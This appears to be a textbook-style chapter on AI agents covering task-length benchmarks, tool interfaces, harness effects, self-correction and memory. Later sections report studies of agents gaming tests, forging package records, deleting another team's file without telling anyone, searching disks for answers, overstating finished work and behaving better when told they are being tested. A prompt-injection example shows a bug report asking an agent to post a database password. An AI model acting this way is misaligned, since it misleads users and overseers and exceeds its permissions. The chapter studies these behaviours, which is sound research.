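The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. An agent might also run all night on a ten-minute task and fail. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because the agent could solve them in any order or in parallel.

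GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this wide range to a shortage of tasks hard enough to test the model.

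METR (2026) had already tried to extend the range in January by enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. By May it was labelling any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release and could not find the model's upper limit with 38 of the hardest software tasks.

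METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that credits the figure to The Information. The horizon of the leading models has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new collection contains much longer tasks than before, but the human completion times for most of them are again estimates.

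The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would bias the doubling time.

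Equal proportional gains in time horizon can also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

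A larger question is how closely METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people who attempt them are new to the material, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project could be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of that employee's work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

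The November tests included some of this less tidy work. In one task, models had to design evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In METR's June evaluation, Mythos 5 had a similar difficulty with an open-ended research task. It made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, so carrying out its steps more accurately would not have helped.

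Companies' own data indicate much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from the method, because METR did not measure those horizons directly and the extrapolation relies on the models' scores on other benchmarks. The companies also chose and timed tasks in their own ways. Even so, the gap is too large to safely assume that an agent with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks can take over a week of somebody's job.

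## How tools and interfaces shape what an agent does

An agent can carry out its plan only with the tools its harness provides, and its only evidence of what happened is what those tools return. Suppose the developer who is converting the shop's prices to cents lets the agent look up real orders, so that it can check the totals. In simplified form, the harness would put a definition like this into the prompt:

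```
{
  "name": "find_orders",
  "description": "Find a customer's orders. Totals are in cents.",
  "parameters": {
    "customer_id": "text, required",
    "status": "pending, shipped or delivered; optional"
  }
}
```

The last part is the parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. To use the tool, the model produces a call that fits the schema:

```
{
  "name": "find_orders",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1042", "status": "shipped" }
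}
```

Some tools return images, such as screenshots, and others return text, such as "order 881, total 2499". Here 2499 means $24.99, but a model that isn't told the total is in cents might read it as $2,499 and "correct" code that was already right.

A schema cannot convey everything about how to use a tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a tool for creating support tickets. Its schema requires the due date to be text, but the model has to guess whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%.

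The wording of a result also affects the next action. In the Educated Guesswork tutorial, for example, the heating tool's empty reply confused the model. The coding harness in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) guards against this kind of confusion. If a command prints nothing, the harness returns a message that the command ran successfully. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the harness discards it, shows the model the error and the affected code, and prompts the model to try again. The model can then correct the edit immediately instead of running tests on broken code.

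### Four kinds of interface

Named functions such as find_orders give an agent the narrowest access. The model receives only what the functions return and can take only the actions they provide. In return, Zhu and Cai point out, the service can check who is calling, reject malformed inputs and record each request. A well-formed call can still be wrong, for instance if it contains another customer's number. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested this interface on 15 customer-service tasks for a shop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 tasks in the first run and 13 in an identical second run.

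A command line gives the model one tool that can run almost any program on the machine, and the model sees the text the program prints. The minimal harness mini-swe-agent offers nothing else, and it stops any command after 30 seconds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 642 programming tasks from real software projects. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of them with only a command line, and GLM-5.3 solved 95.6%. The best result with any harness was 99.4%, by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. A command line makes the agent's actions harder to check, because a person or program has to interpret arbitrary commands instead of, for example, a function with two inputs.

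An agent can write a short program that calls tools, instead of calling each one directly. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which of 20 employees have overspent their travel budgets. If the model calls the tools directly, more than 2,000 expense items enter its context and it has to add them up. A program can fetch the items, do the sums and print only the names of the two or three people who overspent. In Anthropic's tests from 2025, this method cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%. Scores on an internal test of finding information rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%.

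When a model acts by writing and running programs, it sees only what those programs print. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a task with a limited number of queries. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of them through an automated script but failed to print the results, so it got no information from them.

The screen is the broadest interface. The harness sends the model screenshots, and the model replies with mouse clicks and key presses. This lets an agent use programs it can't control any other way, but the effect of a click depends on the window layout, the active field and any notification that has just appeared. Zhu and Cai give early results from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. The best agent in the original study completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people, and a later OpenAI system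 reached 38.1%. They treat these scores as historical baselines, so the scores shouldn't be used to judge current agents.

Zhu and Cai recommend using structured calls where they are adequate and the screen as a fallback. They also recommend applying the same permission rules to both. Otherwise, an agent whose refund tool has a $50 limit might get around the limit by clicking through the shop's administration page.

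### The Model Context Protocol and the cost of too many tools

Connecting an agent to a service used to require custom code for each pair, so five agents and 20 services would need 100 connections. Under the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in November 2024, each agent and each service implements the standard once, so the same group would need only 25 implementations.

A service connects by running a program called an MCP server. The harness requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. When the model chooses a tool, the harness forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification also lets a server notify the harness when its list of tools changes.

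A revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released on 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to keep a record of earlier messages to handle the next one, which makes it easier to spread requests across many machines. Under the revised protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can also reply that it needs more information to finish a call, and the harness then resends the request with the answer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the software kits for MCP more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory lists over 950 servers.

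The standard governs the format of the messages. Zhu and Cai stress that it does not make a tool safe or a server trustworthy. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of that step to each application.

Because tools are now easy to connect, developers can overload an agent with them. Anthropic describes a setup of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens. That is more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window before the user has typed anything. Models also mix up tools that have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

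One remedy, the default in Claude Code, is to load a tool's definition only when the model searches for it. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% with the full list loaded to 74%, and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* suggests presenting the tools as files that the agent opens when needed. In its example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, though the reduction in practice would depend on how many tools a task requires.

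Developers can also remove tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from the software company Vercel. Its agent's success rate on the company's own tasks rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut the agent's tools from 15 to two.

### SWE-agent: an interface designed for a model

SWE-agent was an early test of whether language models need different tools from people. Yang and colleagues kept the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, and changed its tools. They gave it an ordinary command line and special commands for working with code. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. An edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. Search commands listed up to 50 matches, and if there were more, the model got a message to narrow its query. The harness also reduced all but the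 last five tool outputs to a single line each.

On 300 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, the model solved 18.0% with this interface and 11.0% with a plain command line when the prompt included a worked example. Without the example, it solved 16.3% and 7.3%. The interface therefore raised the score by seven to nine percentage points. Yang and colleagues give a larger gain of 10.7 points in their introduction because they compare SWE-agent with the example to the command line without it.

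They then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of tool outputs | 15.0% |

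The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a text-replacement program that gave no view of the result. The model did worse with the search that showed one match at a time, as a person's text editor does, than with no search commands. It tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or fill its context window. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since three percentage points amount to only nine tasks.

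Even with the syntax check, 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of that drop may be because edits that fail once tend to be harder. The drop also fits the earlier finding that mistakes in a model's history make further mistakes more likely.

The need for special commands seems to have shrunk as models have improved. Two members of the SWE-agent team, Lieret and Yang, later developed mini-swe-agent, the harness with only a command line.

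### How much the harness changes the score

Dan and colleagues tested this directly in 2026 by running three models in three harnesses. Pi and OpenCode have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files, while mini-swe-agent does not.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

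The dedicated tools gave no consistent advantage. Changing the harness hardly affected the two stronger models' scores, but Inkling's varied by 7.5 points. The effect of a harness may be larger than these tasks show, because models that already solve over 95% of them have little room to improve. The harness sometimes made a large difference to token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, whereas GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses.

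Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger effect with three other models on 100 coding tasks. Switching harness changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching model within one harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5. They conclude that, for comparable models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. The experiment's design favoured that result, because they chose models with very similar scores on a public leaderboard and their weakest harness could neither shorten the context nor retry failed calls.

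The largest gaps tend to appear when a harness is poorly suited to the task. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of coding tasks in SWE-agent but only 34% in a general-purpose harness.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three harnesses on general research questions rather than coding tasks. One harness used the simple ReAct loop, another wrote a plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from six points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 14 points, or 28 excluding runs affected by a software defect. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. The ReAct harness also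 had different web tools from the other two, so the gaps cannot be attributed to planning alone.

In METR's tests, neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the harness it was compared with. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct harness, then resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, which gives almost no indication of which harness is better. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of the samples. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering further help.

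Chance can account for much of the spread in scores on small tests. On the 15 customer-service tasks above, changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks, but repeating a test with nothing changed also moved the score by 13 points.

A harness can also change which model appears to be best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agreed when ranking the same models. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web tasks. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.004 to 0.577.

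These studies suggest that a poor harness can limit a good model's performance, while the choice between two good harnesses often changes the cost more than the score. The evidence for the second point comes mostly from coding, where a command line already gives the model nearly everything it needs.

### How tools shape the answer

Tools can also let an agent find an answer instead of working it out. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model with internet access had copied the published solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the successes had depended on copying.

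A user may want the agent to copy a correct solution, but a search can also return a bad one. Looking things up can keep an agent from inventing facts, as it did in the ReAct experiment, but the answer then depends on what the search finds. If the first page the agent opens gives an outdated rule for rounding sales tax, the agent may build that rule into the shop's invoices.

Incomplete tool output can also mislead an agent, as it did in LOCA-bench when an agent saw only part of a shop's catalogue. Returning everything does not always help. SWE-agent did worse with whole files than with 100 lines at a time. It is better to state how much is missing, as SWE-agent's viewer does, so that the model has a reason to look further.

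Models sometimes invent parts of a tool call. A model can name a tool that doesn't exist, but the harness catches this easily because it looks up the name and finds no matching function. The tutorial's harness then stops with an error, though it could instead send the error to the model and let it choose again. An invented input is harder to catch because the call can be valid in every other respect, as it was when the model in the tutorial made up "living room".

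A model can also misreport what a tool returned. In one run of the Educated Guesswork tutorial, the small model received a temperature reading of 25 but told the user that it had no access to real-time data and suggested using a thermometer.

Stronger models have produced a subtler kind of false result. During the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tests, agents sometimes could not download a software package the code needed because the researchers had blocked network access. Gemini 3.8 Flash fabricated package records or altered stored packages in only three of its 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a package version. These solutions all passed the tests in the agent's own workspace but failed when the researchers applied the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project. A user who saw only the passing tests would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

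The workspace can produce a false result even when nothing has been forged. In 13 of the 5,778 runs in the harness comparison, the agent rebuilt a component with a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) from the one the grader used, and the grader then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted these runs as failures, although the cause was how the harness had set up the machine.

### How prompt injection enters through tools

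Some misleading tool output is deliberate. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. Suppose the shop accepts bug reports from the public. One report describes a rounding error and includes an instruction for any agent working on the problem to post the database password in its reply. When the developer asks the agent to fix the bug, the agent opens the report and the harness adds the whole text to the prompt.

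The model now has the developer's request and the stranger's instruction in the same sequence of tokens. The harness labels the report as tool output, and a well-trained model will usually give it less weight than the user's message. But the label does not prevent the model from following the stranger's instruction. The agent also cannot ignore every instruction in a tool's output, because a useful bug report includes instructions too, such as which buttons to press to reproduce the error.

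Any tool that returns other people's writing can let in an injection, including tools that read web pages, emails, comments in code or text in a screenshot. MCP servers add another route because the harness puts their tool descriptions into the prompt. The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's other tools. An agent that can only read the report might give the developer bad advice, but one that can also read the shop's settings and post replies could reveal the password.

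Keeping material out of the prompt reduces the risk. With the code execution method Anthropic describes, a program can copy customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to a sales system without showing them to the model. This works only when the agent doesn't need to read the data. An agent has to read a bug report to fix the bug, so harnesses also need to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

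## Learning from feedback, within a task and between tasks

Suppose the agent converting the shop's prices to cents runs the tests and finds an invoice for $2,499 that should be $24.99. It traces the fault to a template that still treats the total as dollars. People would say the agent has learned something, but they use "learning" for three different processes, and the finding lasts much longer in some than in others.

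| Process | What changes | What persists |
|---|---|---|
| Using results in the context | The text the model reads on its next call | Nothing, unless the user resumes the session |
| Keeping notes or skills | Files that the harness can load later | The files, until someone edits or deletes them |
| Training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | The new weights, in every session that uses that model |

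Only training changes the model, so if the agent finds the faulty template on Monday and keeps no notes, it has to find it again on Tuesday. Even within one session, compaction can remove the finding.

### Sources of feedback within a task

Error messages are the easiest feedback to get. They often name the file and line at fault, which helps; *AhaPro* (2026) cites research finding that models correct their reasoning better when they know where the error is. But an error message appears only when something stops the program, and a program can print an invoice with a wrong price of $2,499 without stopping. A test can detect this mistake if somebody has specified the correct price.

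When there is no test, the agent can review its own work. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) calls this intrinsic feedback, because it relies only on what the model already knows. Feedback from tools, people or reference material is extrinsic.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential method that combined the two. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator decides whether it succeeded. After a failure, a model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping only the last one to three notes. In one simulated chore, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp and failed. The model then wrote that the agent should find the lamp first, and the second attempt worked.

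The agent completed 130 of 134 chores in ALFWorld this way, over 12 trials. Its evaluator was a crude rule that made it start again if it kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions. For programming problems, the agent wrote its own tests. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%, but the score on MBPP, a similar set, fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

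Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 68% with both tests and written reflections, 60% with only tests, and 52% with only reflections. A gap of eight percentage points is only four problems, so the figures are uncertain. Still, the explanation for the worst result is plausible: without tests, the agent could not tell when its code was right and went on to break it.

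*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) objected to another of Reflexion's experiments, in which the agent answered questions based on Wikipedia. The harness compared each answer with the correct one and asked for another attempt only if they differed. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and its score could not fall. The method also requires the correct answers in advance, and in practice anyone who had them would not need the model.

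Huang and colleagues then tested self-review without the correct answers. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review and to 89.0% after two. When the harness used the correct answers to decide when to stop, the score rose to 97.5%. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because it often switched to another option when asked to review its answer.

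Newer models do better, mainly where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models revise their answers without outside help. In one set of problems, called SAT, the models had to find true or false values that satisfy a long logical formula. These are hard to find but easy to check. Another set comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The table shows the share of all answers that revision corrected or made wrong.

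| Model | SAT: corrected | SAT: spoiled | HLE: corrected | HLE: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five, gained little on HLE because it spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models already correct themselves while reasoning, which leaves less for a second pass to fix. They did not compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as voting among several fresh answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. They also did not test programming. *More Yap Less Meaning* reports that in small models, even those trained to reason, longer self-correction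 is eventually associated with lower accuracy.

A second model can also judge the work, and it has the advantage of not being the author, but this does not guarantee good judgment. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the GSM8K problems. The debate scored 83.0% after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Specific instructions help a model judge agents' reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to look for false claims in such reports. The model scored 93% on a measure that balances performance on honest and false reports when given a list of the kinds of false claim to check for. It scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

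People can provide information that no test or model has. For example, only the developer knows that the discount should not apply to gift cards. But correction takes time. When users in Yang and colleagues' sample challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, not counting the time users spent reading, thinking and typing.

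### Why the checker matters

All of these sources can act as a checker, which accepts or rejects an attempt. Suppose the agent gets half its attempts right, and the checker accepts 95% of right work and 20% of wrong work. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 475 of the 500 right ones and 100 of the 500 wrong ones. So 475 of the 575 accepted attempts, or 83%, are right.

In general, if an attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right work with probability t and wrong work with probability f, the share of accepted work that is right is

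pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts everything, t = f = 1 and the formula gives p, so the agent's work is no more reliable than it was without a checker (50% in this example).

In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the original odds that the work is right, p to 1 − p, by t/f to give the odds that accepted work is right. In the example, t/f is 4.75. Since t cannot exceed 1, nearly all the improvement a decent checker can make comes from lowering f.

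| Attempts that are right | Accepted work that is right, f = 20% | Accepted work that is right, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 35% | 84% |

A checker that accepts 95% of right work and 20% of wrong work (f = 20%) is much less useful on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, about two-thirds of the work the checker accepts is wrong.

This accounts for Reflexion's mixed results. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the answers that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. These figures are one minus the result of the formula, not f. Of the MBPP answers that failed the tests, 59% were correct, so the agent often tried to repair code that already worked.

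Retrying until the checker accepts something produces more accepted work, but if the attempts are independent, it does not raise the share of that work that is right. Each accepted attempt has the same 83% chance of being right, whether it is the first or the tenth. Retrying also gets work accepted on tasks the agent cannot do at all. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong attempts (f = 20%), ten wrong attempts have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

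### Passing the test without doing the task

So far, f has measured unintended mistakes that pass the check. But an agent can also try to pass the check without solving the task. If the invoice test expects 2499, the agent can write code that returns 2499 for that one order, or edit the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the reward a model receives in training for passing such checks.

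*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this by giving them programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The researchers changed the tests in existing tasks to contradict the written description. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one test had a wrong expected value, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests or added special cases. Others redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded, or counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

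Cheating rates depended heavily on the conditions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when stricter instructions replaced loose ones. On the larger projects, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success on the original tasks rose only from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced honest success. Letting agents stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

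Cheating rates vary widely among current models. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which used impossible versions of the short problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Sonnet cheated on 43% of the tasks with one wrong value and on none of those with contradictory tests, where a single special case cannot work.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, covers a broader range of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of built software deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines results from the tracker with others in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти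 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Low cheating rates on a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a test environment's prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaves better when told about a test, it may also do so when it recognises one unaided. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. On peralice's wider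 set of tests, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time, so the choice of scenarios clearly matters too.

Cheating is harder to define when the task is possible. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a small data reader to an operating system. The agents could run tests of individual features, such as each command in a database, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

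Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Other agents built features that worked separately but failed together, which an honest programmer with too few tests might also do. In both cases, the larger the program, the less a developer can infer about it from a full set of passing tests.

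Agents also search for existing answers to the problems they are given. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models 20 hard problems from large software projects, after blocking the network and removing later versions of the code. Nearly all the models searched for the official fix anyway. They usually first tried to solve the problem themselves, then searched the project's history when they got stuck, and some went on to search the whole disk. The fixes weren't there, but Gui points out that the same search on a developer's own machine could reach the developer's other projects and passwords.

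Forbidding such behaviour helps but does not always work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, finds that agents sometimes break a rule against cheating even while mentioning the rule in their reasoning.

### False reports of success

An agent can also mislead the user without changing a test, by reporting work it did not do or results it did not get. Yang and colleagues describe a user whose database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only then that its code was discarding every command, because each block began with a comment.

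That agent may have believed its report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce, describes a case in which the agent had the facts. It had deleted a test that it could not get to work, and its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary to the user had a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted".

Estimates of how common false reports are depend heavily on the definition, because many reports contain a false or unsupported claim but few involve severe overselling. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, and found at least one such claim in 37%. Zhang found severe overselling, defined as blatant and persistent or having serious consequences, in 1.8% of sessions from the same collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

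Agents also give false reports when the task is feasible and nothing has gone wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. The files fitted in every model's context window, and a file counted as read if the agent opened enough of it to see one distinctive line. Even so, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the files it had skipped.

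The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Grok-4.6 failed to mention skipped files in 54 of its 100 reports and falsely claimed to have covered everything in eight. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about skipped files, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 100 reports. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

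Asking agents for a report can get them to admit some kinds of misconduct. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents admitted the special case all 55 times they had cheated. Without being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote the user no text. But when Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain the scope of their reviews, the explanations were still misleading for most of the incomplete reviews. This difference may arise because an agent's history records a special case it added but not a file it skipped, so the agent would have to compare its history with the list of files to notice the omission. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

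### Notes and skills that outlast the task

To keep a finding for later sessions, an agent or a person has to write it down. The simplest method is a memory file, ordinary text that the harness loads at the start of a session or the agent searches when needed. After the price conversion, the agent might record that all totals are now in cents and that the accounting program needs a separate update. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists users' preferences, records of earlier work, facts about the field and resolved ambiguities among the things memory systems store.

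A skill records how to do something, and a collection of skills is called a skill library. A skill might consist of instructions for converting a price field, a list of places to check and a script that compares invoices before and after the conversion. Zhou and colleagues note that agents often work out a long procedure afresh each time and do it slightly differently. Using a tested procedure makes the results more consistent. Notes and skills take up the same limited context, so a harness should load only the relevant ones.

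Agents can maintain such notes themselves, but repeatedly rewriting one file is risky. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a model rewrote its notes after each task. One rewrite cut the notes from more than 18,000 tokens to just over 100, and the agent then did worse than it had with no notes.

Their method keeps a "playbook" of short, separate entries instead. One model call attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new or revised entries. Ordinary software merges these into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole thing. The method outperformed earlier ones on tasks in simulated phone apps and on financial questions. But it could make results worse when the agent had no reliable sign of whether its attempts had succeeded.

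That weakness follows from the checker formula. If an agent saves a lesson from every accepted attempt, and 17% of accepted attempts are wrong, then about one lesson in six comes from faulty work. Once saved, a mistake affects every later task that uses the note. For example, if an agent wrongly records that shipping fees were already in cents, the next agent reads this as an established fact and has less reason to check it than the first agent had.

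Even correct notes go out of date, for instance when the developer updates the accounting program and nobody edits the file. A prompt injection can also last longer if an agent copies the planted instruction into its memory. People can at least find and delete a bad note, because it is ordinary text.

Reflexion's results suggest that the content of the notes matters too. On the Wikipedia questions, written reflections raised accuracy by eight points more than showing the agent only its last attempt. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent wrote unhelpful reflections and did not improve.

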